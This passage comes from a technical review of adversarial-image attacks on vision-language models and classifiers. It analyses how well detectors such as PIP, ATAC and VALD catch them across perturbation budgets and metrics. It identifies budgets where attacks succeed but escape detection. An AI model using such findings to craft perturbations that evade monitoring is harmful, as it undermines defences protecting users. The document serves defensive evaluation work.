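The untargeted attack is the hardest to detect on average, as predicted. The query version of AttackVLM is easier to detect than the transfer version. This also fits the prediction, because the query version's extra refinement should bring the caption closer to the attacker's unrelated text.

But the transfer version and Attack-Bard are less than three points apart, and the transfer version's range falls entirely within Attack-Bard's. The tests also differ in ways other than the attacker's aim. BLIP-2 wrote captions in the AttackVLM tests and longer descriptions in the Attack-Bard test, and Fares and colleagues don't match the attacks by budget or success rate. The order could easily change in a controlled test.

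### The closest matched comparison

A fair comparison of attack aims would use the same model, images and budget, and attacks that succeed equally often. Such comparisons are scarce. One obstacle is that, on models that generate answers, a targeted attack usually needs far more steps to match an untargeted one's success rate, so the two attacks differ in computation as well as aim.

Classification with CLIP avoids most of this difficulty because a targeted attack only has to produce a different label. In *ATAC*, Su and Balogh (2025) tested attacks with both aims on CLIP at 4/255. ATAC is a defence that corrects embeddings, but its method for selecting which images to correct works like a detector.

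ATAC makes five copies of the image, one flipped and four rotated, and computes how far each copy's embedding has moved from the original's:

dᵢ = E(xᵢ) − E(x)

τ = (1/5) · Σᵢ cos( dᵢ, d̄ )

Here d̄ is the average of the five movements, and τ measures how well they agree in direction. For a clean image, the copies should drift in different directions. Five equally long movements at right angles to one another give a τ of about 0.45. For an attacked image, altering the picture weakens the attack, so all the copies should move back towards the original content, and τ should be close to 1. If τ exceeds 0.85, ATAC moves the embedding a long way along d̄ and classifies the result. (The paper prints the subtraction in dᵢ the other way round, which would move the embedding away from the copies, so this is presumably a slip.)

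The table gives CLIP's average accuracy on six datasets. On clean images from these datasets, CLIP without ATAC has an accuracy of about 61%.

| Attack | Accuracy without ATAC | Accuracy with ATAC |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, using the correct label | 0.03% | 81.36% |
| The same, stopping at the first wrong answer | 0.03% | 54.13% |
| Untargeted, pushing the embedding away without using the label | 10.04% | 37.51% |
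| Targeted | 0.21% | 35.44% |

The first and last rows come closest to a matched comparison. Both attacks leave CLIP with almost no correct answers, but ATAC recovers more than twice as many under the untargeted attack as under the targeted one. Equal success here means only that both attacks removed the correct label. Su and Balogh don't report how often the targeted attack produced its target label.

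The 81.36% is suspicious because it is higher than CLIP's accuracy on clean images. Su and Balogh attribute this to the attack's use of the correct label. The attack pushes directly away from that label, so ATAC can find it by moving in the opposite direction. An untargeted attack that doesn't use the label gives ATAC no such direction to reverse, and ATAC does almost as badly against it as against the targeted attack. Much of the gap between the aims may therefore come from how the standard untargeted attack uses the label, and less of it from the target itself.

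Su and Balogh also argue that targeted attacks shift the embedding less. If so, these attacks should be harder to detect from the size or stability of the embedding's movement. The accuracy figures can't confirm this because they don't show whether ATAC missed an attack or detected it and corrected the embedding in the wrong direction.

The figures set a lower limit on how many attacks ATAC detected. If τ stays below the threshold, ATAC does not correct the embedding, and almost every attacked image gets a wrong label, so nearly every correct answer must come from an image that ATAC flagged. Its recall was at least 81% for the untargeted attack and at least 35% for the targeted one, but it could have been close to 100% for both. The lower limit for targeted attacks varies widely between datasets, from about 88% on STL-10 to 8% on FGVC-Aircraft, which contains aircraft photographs.

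Su and Balogh report that τ separates clean from attacked images with an AUC of nearly 100%, but they don't give a separate figure for targeted attacks. That figure would show whether ATAC fails to detect targeted attacks or detects them but fails to repair them.

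## How the size of the perturbation changes detection

A detector can fail when only the attack's target changes or only its perturbation budget does. The attackers considered here try only to fool the model. Attackers who know about the detector can make larger perturbations hard to detect too.

### PIP's recall at four budgets

Zhang and colleagues, who developed PIP, trained its classifier on images attacked at a perturbation budget of 8/255 and tested it at three other budgets without retraining. The 2024 test covered one model, InstructBLIP with Vicuna-7B, under untargeted attacks on the language model's output. The counts of clean images are calculated from the published precision.

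| Budget | Attacked images flagged, out of 1,000 | Clean images flagged, out of 1,000 | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 382 | 10 | 38.2% |
| 4/255 | 828 | 10 | 82.8% |
| 8/255 | 965 | 10 | 96.5% |
| 16/255 | 985 | 10 | 98.5% |

PIP misses 618 of 1,000 attacked images at a perturbation budget of 2/255, compared with 35 at the budget it was trained on. The false alarm rate is 1% throughout, so a stricter threshold can't explain the drop in detection. Zhang and colleagues seem generous in presenting the 2/255 result as a sign that PIP generalises to weaker attacks, since it misses most of the attacks at that strength.

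The attack at 2/255 may also have been weaker than the budget allowed. Zhang and colleagues used PGD steps of 2/255 and don't mention reducing the step size for the smaller budget. If they kept that step size and started from the clean image, a pixel value of 100 could only become 98, 100 or 102. Smaller steps could probably produce a more effective perturbation, which might be easier or harder to detect.

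### How fast the signal grows

Recall can jump even when a detector's score changes gradually, because it counts only the images above the threshold. A simple model helps to separate the two. Suppose the scores of clean images follow a normal distribution, and the scores of attacked images have the same spread but a mean that is d standard deviations higher. A false alarm rate of 1% puts the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the clean mean, so

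recall = Φ(d − 2.33)

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. At 2/255, a recall of 38.2% corresponds to z = −0.30, which gives d = 2.03. The same model predicts PIP's recall at a looser threshold and its AUC, which is Φ(d/√2).

| Budget | Measured recall, 1% false alarms | Shift d | Predicted recall, 5% false alarms | Predicted AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 38.2% | 2.0 | 65% | 92% |
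| 4/255 | 82.8% | 3.3 | 95% | 99% |
| 8/255 | 96.5% | 4.1 | 99% | 99.8% |
| 16/255 | 98.5% | 4.5 | 99.8% | 99.9% |

Each doubling of the budget adds less to the signal. Going from 2/255 to 4/255 adds 1.2 standard deviations, going to 8/255 adds another 0.9, and going to 16/255 adds another 0.4. PIP therefore detects small perturbations better than it would if the signal were proportional to the budget. In that case, d at 2/255 would be a quarter of its value at 8/255, and recall would be about 10% instead of 38%. But if d halves again at 1/255, recall there would be only about 9%.

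One possible reason for the slowdown is that the attack is designed to change the answer, not the attention weights that PIP uses. Once the answer is wrong, a larger budget does not necessarily change attention much more.

The exact values of d depend on assuming equal spread. If the scores of attacked images were twice as spread out as those of clean ones, the four shifts would be about 1.7, 4.2, 6.0 and 6.7, but the signal would still level off above 4/255.

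Here too, AUC hides a weakness: the predicted 92% at 2/255 goes with a recall below 40% at 1% false alarms.

### The danger zone

A perturbation budget is dangerous if attacks of that size change the model's output but the detector misses most of them. Standard attacks often change the input much more than they need to, so a test that uses only these attacks may not cover the dangerous budgets.

In *The Odds are Odd*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) measured this excess on image classifiers. They moved step by step from a clean image to its attacked version and recorded where the label changed. On average, it changed 43% of the way along. For an attack at 8/255, their usual budget on CIFAR-10, that is about 3.4/255. The rest of the perturbation pushed the image deeper into the wrong class. Attacked images ended up an average of 0.37 from the nearest class boundary, compared with 0.27 for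 clean images.

Finding the danger zone requires both the recall and the attack success rate at each budget, and Zhang and colleagues report only the recall. The success rate would limit how many attacks could both succeed and escape PIP. If a share s of attacks succeeds, the share that succeeds undetected is at least s minus the recall, and at most the smaller of s and the share that the detector misses. At 2/255, this gives:

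| Assumed success rate | Lowest possible undetected success rate | Highest possible undetected success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 51.8% | 61.8% |
| 60% | 21.8% | 60% |
| 30% | 0% | 30% |

PIP's low recall at 2/255 could therefore be a serious weakness or a fairly harmless one, depending on how often the missed attacks changed the model's output. A high success rate is plausible, since Schlarmann and Hein ruined OpenFlamingo's captions at only 1/255, but that was a different model. This leaves open whether an operator should care about missed attacks that changed nothing.

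### Damage and detection in driving scenes

Klingner, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations in Multi-Task Perception*, measured both the damage from attacks and how well the attacks were detected. They studied a network that analyses street photographs, not a vision-language model. It estimates the distance to each point and labels each pixel as road, car and so on.

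The detector relies on edges. The outline of a car in the photograph should also appear in the distance map and in the map of labels. An attack tends to disturb these outputs, so the edges no longer line up. The detector works as follows:

1. It extracts the edges from the photograph, the distance map and the label map.
2. It compares each of the three pairs with SSIM, a measure of how similar small patches of two images are.
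3. It raises an alarm if at least two of the three similarities fall below their thresholds.

Klingner and colleagues set the thresholds to give a false alarm rate of 5%. They measure attack strength as the root-mean-square change over all pixel values. This equals the largest change to any value if all values change by the same amount, as in the one-step attack FGSM, but it can be smaller in a multi-step attack. The table gives recall at different strengths on two datasets of street scenes. Gaussian noise is random rather than chosen by an attacker.

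| Images | Perturbation | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | FGSM | 6% | 11% | 42% | 97% | 100% |
| KITTI | PGD | 6% | 5% | 31% | 71% | 96% |
| KITTI | Gaussian noise | 6% | 12% | 49% | 96% | 100% |
| Cityscapes | FGSM | 9% | 43% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Cityscapes | PGD | 10% | 37% | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| Cityscapes | Gaussian noise | 11% | 49% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

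Klingner and colleagues report that PGD at strengths up to 4/255 can badly mislead the network without being detected, and that the detector reliably catches every perturbation from 8/255 upward. The second claim holds for the attacks on Cityscapes but not for all those on KITTI, where at 8/255 the detector misses 29% of PGD images and 26% of images from BIM, another multi-step attack.

Under the normal model, the edge detector's shift for PGD on KITTI is about 0 at 2/255, 1.1 at 4/255, 2.2 at 8/255 and 3.4 at 16/255. These values are rough because the detector takes a vote instead of using a single score. It has no signal at 2/255, probably because the outputs must change a good deal before their edges move. PIP shows a clearly different pattern, with a shift of 2.0 at 2/255 that then levels off. A result at one budget therefore can't be converted to another without knowing how that detector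 responds.

The detector also flags Gaussian noise about as often as it flags FGSM attacks, although random noise usually does less harm than an attack of the same size. It seems to respond to disturbed outputs in general, so a noisy camera could trigger it.

A detector's design affects how large a perturbation can be and still escape detection. Klingner and colleagues trained the network to make its edges agree on clean images, which raised recall for FGSM on KITTI at 8/255 from 70% to 97%. Replacing SSIM with a plain pixel-by-pixel difference lowered recall to 58%. At 1/255, recall for all of these versions was close to the false alarm rate.

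Klingner and colleagues suggest that because detection works on large perturbations, the network itself only has to resist perturbations up to some limit between 4/255 and 8/255, which adversarial training could help it do.

### Thinning out a perturbation

Reducing the budget is one way to weaken an attack. Roth and colleagues also weakened attacks by keeping each entry of the perturbation δ with probability q and setting the rest to zero. With q at 0.5, about half of the pixel values return to their clean values, while the others still change by the full amount. They defined the attack's effective strength as the success rate of the remaining perturbation.

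Their detector adds random noise to the image and tracks the classifier's scores. Let y be the class the model predicts, z another class, f the score of a class and η the noise. The detector computes

g = [ f_z(x + η) − f_y(x + η) ] − [ f_z(x) − f_y(x) ]

The quantity g measures how much adding noise to an image raises the score of class z relative to the predicted class. Noise partly undoes an attack, so it should raise the true class's relative score more on an attacked image than on a clean one. The detector averages g over many noise samples and flags the image if the average for any class is too far above the values for clean images.

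For example, suppose the model scores an image 9 for "cat" and 7 for "dog", and noise changes the average scores to 8 and 7.5. The gap shrinks from 2 to 0.5, so g is 1.5. If g for clean cat pictures averages 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.4, this picture's g is three standard deviations above the mean, and the picture may really show a dog.

As the budget or q increased, the classifier's own accuracy fell and the detection rate rose. Roth and colleagues also used the noise test to correct the labels of flagged images, which made up for the lost accuracy across the whole range. If many successful attacks had escaped detection at intermediate strengths, the corrected accuracy should have dipped there. So on CIFAR-10 there seems to have been little or no range of strengths at which the detector missed many successful attacks, at least when attackers didn't try to evade it.

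The results on ImageNet also show that a perturbation of 2/255 isn't inherently hard to detect. Roth and colleagues used the smallest perturbation size at which almost all attacks succeeded, 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet. The attack at 2/255 reduced the accuracy of five ImageNet classifiers from 69–77% to 6–7%. Their detector caught 99.6–99.9% of the attacked images, with false alarm rates of 0.3–1.9%. PIP's recall at the same perturbation size was 38.2%.

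The models and detectors are too different for a direct comparison, but perturbation size alone can't explain such a gap. An ImageNet picture has far more pixels than a CIFAR-10 one, so an attacker can do more with the same ε. Detection probably depends more on how ε compares with the smallest value that works on that model, and on whether the detector measures something the attack has to disturb.

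The number of search steps made little difference in these tests. Detection rates stayed nearly constant from 10 to 1,000 PGD steps.

In 2017, Metzen and colleagues had already compared how well detectors caught attacks on CIFAR-10 images with how much those attacks reduced the classifier's accuracy. Some attacks limited the change to each pixel, with budgets from 1/255 to 4/255, and others limited the total size of the change. The detectors correctly classified more than 80% of images as clean or attacked for every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and more than 90% for every attack that cut it below 10%. Half of the images were clean, so guessing would give 50%, and a detector with 80% accuracy could still miss a fifth of attacks and flag a fifth of clean images.

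### VALD: larger attacks are harder to repair

Kadvil and colleagues tested VALD on LLaVA at perturbation budgets of 8/255, 16/255 and 24/255. For each budget, they report how similar the final captions are to human captions, but not the recall. VALD replaces the caption of any image that it flags in both stages. They also report scores for FARE, a version of LLaVA whose image encoder was adversarially trained at 4/255. On clean images, the similarity scores are 0.722 with no defence, 0.672 with FARE and 0.723 with VALD.

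| Attack | Budget | No defence | FARE | VALD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MF-ii | 8/255 | 0.282 | 0.617 | 0.726 |
| MF-ii | 16/255 | 0.268 | 0.570 | 0.716 |
| MF-ii | 24/255 | 0.262 | – | 0.704 |
| MixAttack | 8/255 | 0.603 | 0.644 | 0.720 |
| MixAttack | 16/255 | 0.440 | 0.586 | 0.701 |
| MixAttack | 24/255 | 0.346 | – | 0.673 |
| M-Attack | 8/255 | 0.429 | 0.671 | 0.702 |
| M-Attack | 16/255 | 0.360 | 0.517 | 0.673 |
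| M-Attack | 24/255 | 0.341 | – | 0.623 |

A larger perturbation can be easier to detect but harder to undo. As the perturbation budget grows, PIP's recall improves but VALD's captions get worse. VALD builds its repaired caption from altered copies of the image, and a larger perturbation is more likely to survive blurring or compression and corrupt the captions of those copies as well.

The scores limit how many harmful attacks VALD could have missed at 8/255, though they don't show whether its recall falls there. Running the repair on every clean image gives an average score of 0.733. If repaired captions of attacked images score no higher than that, VALD missed at most about 2% of MF-ii attacks with typical damage at 8/255, because more misses would have pulled the average below 0.726. Missed attacks that left the caption intact would not lower the average in this way.

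Kadvil and colleagues also compare VALD with SmoothVLM, an earlier defence that asks the model about masked copies of the image and picks an answer from the majority. Their claim that VALD's advantage grows with the perturbation budget holds for MixAttack, but the advantage barely changes for MF-ii and disappears for M-Attack, where SmoothVLM scores 0.648 at 24/255 and VALD 0.623.

FARE fits the division of labour that Klingner and colleagues proposed. Under M-Attack at 8/255 it scores 0.671, almost the same as on clean images, but at 16/255 it drops to 0.517. A resistant encoder could protect a model at the budgets where a detector is weak, although FARE's resistance comes with poorer captions on clean images. Kadvil and colleagues compare FARE with VALD but don't combine them.

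### Small budgets on newer models

PIP's figures are old. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues report that GeoDetect outperforms PIP, and InstructBLIP is no longer a current model. But tests of newer detectors often use a single budget. Vashagh and Razavi-Far, for example, use one per dataset, about 8/255 or 10/255, in their main comparisons. Roth and colleagues found that nearly every attack on their CIFAR-10 classifiers succeeded at 8/255, so these budgets probably lie above the danger zone.

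Studies of attacks give some idea of where that zone might lie on newer models. The untargeted attacks by Zini and colleagues nearly always succeeded at the smallest budget they tried, about 13/255, and doubling that budget raised success by at most 4 points on any of the four models. Success must therefore rise mainly at smaller budgets.

*On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests very small changes to images on Qwen2.5-VL. It scores the model's text with BERTScore, which compares the words of two texts by their embeddings. As the perturbation budget c rises from 0.002 to 0.005, BERTScore precision falls from 0.896 to 0.847 for an attack called BSA, but only from 0.937 to 0.931 for a second attack. These scores are hard to convert into success rates, because BERTScore tends to be high even for unrelated sentences, and c may not be on the same scale as ε.

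Ordinary image edits also limit how sensitive a detector can be. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) runs its attack at 2, 4, 8 and 16/255. At 8/255, it measures how visible the change is using LPIPS, which estimates how different two images look to a person (0 means identical).

| Change to the image | Average LPIPS |
|---|---|
| Near-lossless JPEG compression | 0.006 |
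| Attack at 8/255 | 0.067 |
| Cropping by two pixels and resizing | 0.074 |

By this measure, an attack at 8/255 changes an image slightly less than a two-pixel crop does, and a smaller attack should change it even less. A detector tuned to catch attacks at 2/255 could therefore start flagging pictures that users have merely cropped or saved again. It may not, because a detector doesn't have to measure visible change, and an attack can disturb a model far more than a crop does. A false alarm rate measured on unedited photographs would not show whether the detector has this problem.

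### Training on one budget and testing on another

PIP's low recall at 2/255 might reflect its training at 8/255 more than a lack of signal. A classifier trained on smaller perturbations could give more weight to the attention changes they cause. Zhang and colleagues didn't retrain PIP at other budgets, but Metzen and colleagues, working with image classifiers, trained detectors on one budget and tested them on the same attack at others. On CIFAR-10, detectors trained on small perturbations worked reasonably well on large ones, but those trained on large perturbations did poorly on small ones. The pattern was similar on a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

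Yin, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Detection with Enhanced Image Difference Features*, found a similar result with another detector. Their detector sharpens the local contrast of an image, filters out the coarse shapes and passes the remaining fine detail to a neural network. They trained it separately on FGSM, PGD and the multi-step attack I-FGSM. Although ε was the same for all three attacks, the root-mean-square changes to the images were about 7.5/255 for FGSM, 5.6/255 for PGD and 2.9/255 for I-FGSM, assuming images of 224 by 224 pixels.

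The table shows detection accuracy on ImageNet, where guessing would score 50%. In each row, the training and test images come from attacks on the same model.

| Attacked model | Trained on I-FGSM, tested on FGSM | Trained on I-FGSM, tested on PGD | Trained on FGSM, tested on I-FGSM | Trained on PGD, tested on I-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 94.3% | 99.2% | 99.0% | 93.0% |
| ResNet50 | 96.2% | 97.2% | 62.4% | 53.8% |
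| ResNet152 | 93.8% | 98.4% | 78.6% | 61.0% |

Detectors trained on the smallest perturbations generalize well on all three models, while those trained on larger ones generalize well on VGG19 but poorly on the two ResNets. The attack algorithm changes along with the perturbation size, so this comparison isolates the effect of size less well than the one by Metzen and colleagues.

Yin and colleagues explain the asymmetry by the position of the detector's decision boundary. Training on large perturbations can leave the boundary far from the clean images, so that the detector classifies images with small perturbations as clean. Training on small perturbations moves the boundary closer to the clean images, and images with larger perturbations then lie well beyond it.

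A closer boundary also produces more false alarms, though. Take a detector with PIP's estimated shifts of 2.0 at 2/255 and 4.5 at 16/255, and put the threshold halfway between the clean and attacked averages from training:

| Training budget | Test budget | Recall | False alarm rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 2/255 | 41% | 1% | 70% |
| 2/255 | 16/255 | Nearly 100% | 16% | 92% |

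Both rows use the same score and differ only in threshold, yet the accuracies show the same kind of asymmetry. If both thresholds were reset to allow 1% false alarms, the two detectors would be identical. Both groups measured accuracy, so their results don't show how much of the advantage comes from learning better features and how much from accepting more false alarms. Measuring recall at a fixed false alarm rate would separate these effects.

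Very small perturbations can also be too hard to learn from. Metzen and colleagues trained one detector on a multi-step attack that limits the total size of the change instead of the change to each pixel. At the smallest of three limits on the ImageNet subset, the detector never did better than guessing. A detector trained at three times that limit reached 78% accuracy on the same small perturbations, so they were detectable, but the first detector had not learned to detect them. Training on a mixture of limits might avoid both problems, but the smallest limits would probably add more failed attacks to the training set, all labeled "adversarial".

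## Attacks that leave the model's behaviour unchanged

Weak attacks often fail, changing the pixels but not the model's answer. A tester then has to decide whether a detector that does not flag such an attack has made a mistake. Papers use different rules for this, and the same detector can have a recall of 50% under one rule and 95% under another.

### Four outcomes

Suppose a tester attacks 1,000 images and 400 of the attacks succeed by the tester's criterion. The detector flags 380 of the successful attacks and 120 of the failed ones.

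| | Detector flags | Detector is silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeds | 380 | 20 | 400 |
| Attack fails | 120 | 480 | 600 |

How to count the 480 silent failures is disputed. They are misses if every altered image counts as an attack, but they are excluded if only successful attacks count.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recall over all attacks | (380 + 120) / 1,000 | 50% |
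| Recall over successful attacks | 380 / 400 | 95% |
| Undetected success rate | 20 / 1,000 | 2% |

As with MirrorCheck, let s be the attack success rate and r the recall over successful attacks. Other detectors may flag failed attacks more often than clean images, so g, the share of failed attacks that the detector flags, replaces the false alarm rate in the formula for recall:

recall over all attacks = s·r + (1 − s)·g

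undetected success rate = s·(1 − r)

Only the first formula contains g, so a detector can raise its overall recall by flagging more failed attacks without stopping any more of the successful ones. A second detector that flags 300 of the 400 successful attacks and 540 of the 600 failed ones would have an overall recall of 84%, compared with the first detector's 50%, but it would let through 100 successful attacks instead of 20. Training could favour detectors like the second one if most of the attacked images in the training set are failed attacks, since most of the reward then comes from recognising those.

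A tester could also treat failed attacks as harmless images, so that flagging one counts as a false alarm. If the example also had 1,000 clean images and the detector flagged 50 of them, treating failed attacks this way would raise the false alarm rate from 5% (50 of 1,000) to 10.6% (170 of 1,600) and lower precision from 90.9% to 69.1%.

AUC also depends on whether failed attacks are labelled as adversarial. If they are, the overall AUC is the average of the AUCs for successful and failed attacks, weighted by the number of each. For example, if the AUC is 98% for successful attacks and 60% for failed ones, and 40% of attacks succeed, the overall AUC is about 75%. Vashagh and Razavi-Far label every attacked image as adversarial, both to train their detector and to compute its AUC. This probably has little effect on their main results, because PGD with full access to an undefended CLIP model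 rarely fails. It would matter more for transferred attacks.

### Papers that score only successful attacks

Qin, Frosst and colleagues proposed the undetected success rate, which they call the undetected rate, in *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (2019). They argued that recall alone is a poor measure because a detector doesn't have to catch attacks that fail.

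The detector redraws the image from the features that the classifier associates with its predicted class, and flags the image if the redrawing is too far from the original. If an attack makes the classifier read a 3 as a 7, the redrawing should look like a 7. The threshold is the distance that 5% of clean images exceed. The table gives results on MNIST (handwritten digits) for two ordinary networks and a capsule network, which keeps a separate group of features for each class. Each cell shows the attack success rate, then the undetected success rate.

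| Network | FGSM, targeted | CW, targeted | CW, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capsule network | 3% / 0% | 99% / 2% | 100% / 19% |
| Ordinary, redraws from the predicted class | 16% / 0% | 89% / 8% | 100% / 28% |
| Ordinary, redraws from all features | 37% / 0% | 100% / 47% | 100% / 63% |

The 0% undetected success rate for FGSM on the capsule network is not very informative, because only 3% of those attacks succeeded. Even a detector that never raised an alarm would have had a rate of 3%. The CW results are more informative about the detector because nearly all of those attacks succeeded. On the capsule network, the targeted and untargeted CW attacks succeed almost equally often, but the untargeted one escapes detection far more often. This fits the prediction for detectors that check the model's answer, since an untargeted attack can succeed by changing the answer to a similar digit,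 such as a 9 for a 4, though these are very simple images.

Several other papers on image classifiers count attacks in a similar way. *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (2019) counts an attack as successful only if it changes the prediction and evades detection, and computes this success rate at every threshold. *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks* (2020) reports the undetected rate next to the false alarm rate. The review *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) compares detectors on successful attacks.

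*Confusing and Detecting ML Adversarial Attacks with Injected Attractors* (2020) measures the detection rate only on successful attacks, then multiplies the attack success rate by the share of those attacks that go undetected. The paper calls the result, the undetected success rate, a fairer measure than the detection rate. A defence may have a low detection rate on successful attacks and still have a very low undetected success rate if it makes such attacks very hard for attackers to find.

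*Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* (2021) uses the same product, the detector's miss rate times the attack success rate. This product is correct only if the miss rate is measured on successful attacks alone. In the example with 1,000 images, the miss rate over all attacks is 50%. Multiplying it by the 40% success rate gives 20%, ten times the true figure of 2%.

*Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics* (2023) gives separate results for successful attacks on images that the classifier had labelled correctly before the attack. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, its detector caught 97.7–100% of these attacks when trained on the same kind of attack.

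The extra condition matters because a wrong answer to an attacked image may have nothing to do with the attack. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) lists a "success rate" for clean images as well as attacked ones. On questions about text in photographs, the rate for LLaVA is 51.2% with clean images and 61.6% under an attack called VT-Attack. For OpenFlamingo, the rates are 90.0% and 98.2%. The paper defines success as turning a correct answer into a wrong one, but the rate for clean images would then be zero, so these figures must count all wrong answers. Most of the apparent successes could be questions that the models would have got wrong anyway. Recall over these "successes" would again include many images on which the attack did not cause the wrong answer.

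### How an attack can move the embedding and still fail

An attacker who works only on an image encoder needs two things to happen before the target model's answer changes. Zhang and colleagues write the target model as an image encoder f, a connecting layer M and a language model L. An image I with perturbation δ, made on some other encoder, transfers if

L( M( f(I + δ) ), T ) ≠ y

where T is the user's question and y is the expected answer. The perturbation must first change what the target's own encoder produces, even if that encoder differs from the attacker's. The change must then pass through the connecting layer and the language model and alter the answer. An attack can pass the first step and fail the second, which leaves a disturbed embedding and a normal answer.

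Results with VT-Attack suggest that attacks commonly leave the model's behaviour unchanged. VT-Attack disturbs the vectors for individual image patches, the relations between them and the image's overall content. The attacker optimised each perturbation on the CLIP encoder ViT-L/14 with a budget of 8/255. The models then captioned the perturbed photographs, and a separate vision-language model judged whether each caption still fitted the clean image.

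| Target model | Its image encoder | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 99.8% |
| LLaVA | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 46.0% |
| InternVL3 | InternViT | 31.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Its own design | 31.4% |
| Kimi-VL | MoonViT | 28.2% |
| BLIP-2 | EVA-CLIP | 27.6% |

For the last four models, an attack may fail at either step. OpenFlamingo and LLaVA use the same type of encoder as the attacker, so the perturbation should disturb the embedding in both. Yet more than half of the attacks fail on LLaVA, while almost none fail on OpenFlamingo. Most of that gap probably arises after the encoder, though some could come from the encoder itself, because LLaVA-1.5 uses a version retrained for larger images.

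One reason the second step can fail is that the language model may not use the parts of the image that the attack disturbs most. Zhang and colleagues compared the 20% of patches that mattered most to the CLIP encoder with the 20% that mattered most to LLaVA as it wrote. The number of patches in both sets, divided by the number in at least one, averaged 0.112. Two random choices of 20% would give 0.111, so the overlap was no better than chance, even though LLaVA gets its image features from a CLIP encoder.

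VT-Attack's perturbations are hardly better targeted. By the same measure, the patches it disturbs most have an overlap of 0.130 with the patches most relevant to a caption. Hiding random patches did only moderate damage to the captions, while hiding the relevant ones did much more. An attack can therefore disturb many patches without affecting those the answer depends on. The study that reports these measurements also proposes an attack that concentrates the perturbation on the relevant patches, which raised the success rate on LLaVA from 46.0% to 55.4%.

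Even a disturbance in the right place may be too small to change the model's wording. Suppose the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 and "wolf" 0.05, and the attack changes these to 0.6 and 0.35. The model's internal numbers have changed a lot, but if it always writes the most likely word, it still writes "dog".

An embedding detector could flag attacks that fail at the second step but has little to detect in those that fail at the first, so its flag rate on failed attacks depends on what share failed at each step.

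### Did VALD miss only harmless attacks?

Kadvil and colleagues argue that the attacks VALD misses are mostly ineffective. To check this, they compared VALD with an "always-on" version that skips detection and repairs the caption of every image. The two versions had nearly identical average scores for similarity to human captions. If the captions of the missed images had been badly wrong, repairing them should have raised the always-on version's score.

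The comparison is most useful for Qwen3-VL, where VALD misses the most attacks. Under MixAttack, it misses 88 of 1,000 images (8.8%). Repairing those as well raises the average score from 0.704 to 0.705. Both versions treat the flagged images the same way, so the whole gain should come from the 88 missed ones, at about 0.011 per image. Repair raises the score of an average MixAttack image by 0.140, from 0.565 to 0.705. On this calculation, the missed images had much less damage to repair.

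The published scores have only three decimal places, which limits the precision of this argument. The true values behind 0.704 and 0.705 could be almost equal or almost 0.002 apart. The table gives the resulting range for each attack.

| Attack on Qwen3-VL | Images missed | Gain per missed image | Range after rounding | Gain per average attacked image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixAttack | 88 | 0.011 | 0 to 0.023 | 0.140 |
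| M-Attack | 45 | 0.044 | 0.022 to 0.067 | 0.207 |
| MF-ii | 13 | 0.077 | 0 to 0.154 | 0.178 |

For MixAttack, the claim holds despite rounding, since even the top of the range is about a sixth of the average gain. For MF-ii, the missed images could have been completely unharmed or nearly as damaged as the rest, because thirteen images are too few to show up clearly in an average over 1,000. M-Attack is the least favourable case for Kadvil and colleagues, because the missed images there recovered at least a tenth and at most a third as much as the average attacked image.

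A small average can also come from a few bad cases. The MixAttack average would be the same whether all 88 missed images were slightly damaged, or about 7 were as damaged as in the average attack and the other 81 were undamaged. For M-Attack, about 10 of the 45 would be that damaged. If the damage were concentrated this way, VALD's undetected success rate on Qwen3-VL would be roughly 0.7% for MixAttack and 1% for M-Attack, far below the shares of attacks it misses (8.8% and 4.5%).

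The results on LLaVA and MiniGPT-v2 add almost no evidence. The scores with and without detection match to three decimals for every attack, but VALD missed only 1 to 9 images in each test. The scores of the 9 MixAttack images it missed on LLaVA could each have risen by up to 0.11 without changing the published average.

Some independent evidence supports the claim. With no defence, the captions of attacked images score 0.484–0.565 on Qwen3-VL, compared with 0.217–0.440 on the other two models, so the attacks do less damage to Qwen3-VL. VALD's recall is also lowest on Qwen3-VL. Of the nine combinations of model and attack, MixAttack on Qwen3-VL does the least damage and has the lowest recall. The pattern does not always hold, since MF-ii does less damage than M-Attack on Qwen3-VL, but VALD still detects more of the MF-ii attacks.

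A bigger problem is that the always-on version relies on the same kinds of altered copies as the detector. If an attack still works on the altered copies, VALD misses the image and the repair fails too, because the captions all contain the same error. A small gain from repair therefore means that the missed images were either undamaged or beyond repair by this method. The first explanation seems more likely for most of them, given how well the repair works on average, but the comparison can't rule out the second.

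Repair also raises scores slightly when there is no attack. On clean images, Qwen3-VL scores 0.725 with always-on repair and 0.723 with no defence. A gain of about 0.002 per missed image would therefore be normal even if every missed attack were harmless.

A caption can keep a high similarity score and still contain important errors. Kadvil and colleagues give an example of a weak attack with only a minor effect, on a picture of a man in a field with two cows. After the attack, the model's caption mentioned one cow and added an apple in the man's hand. A tester who counts any wrong object as a success for the attacker would count this attack as successful.

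Examining each missed image would settle most of this, and there are only 146 on Qwen3-VL across the three attacks. A tester could compare the model's captions of the clean and attacked versions, without any repair, and record whether the content changed and whether the attacker's target appeared. This would show whether many images were slightly damaged or a few were ruined, and whether the attacks were harmless or the damage could not be repaired. It would also measure the undetected success rate directly, rather than inferring it from the third decimal of an average.

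### Reasons to flag an attack that failed

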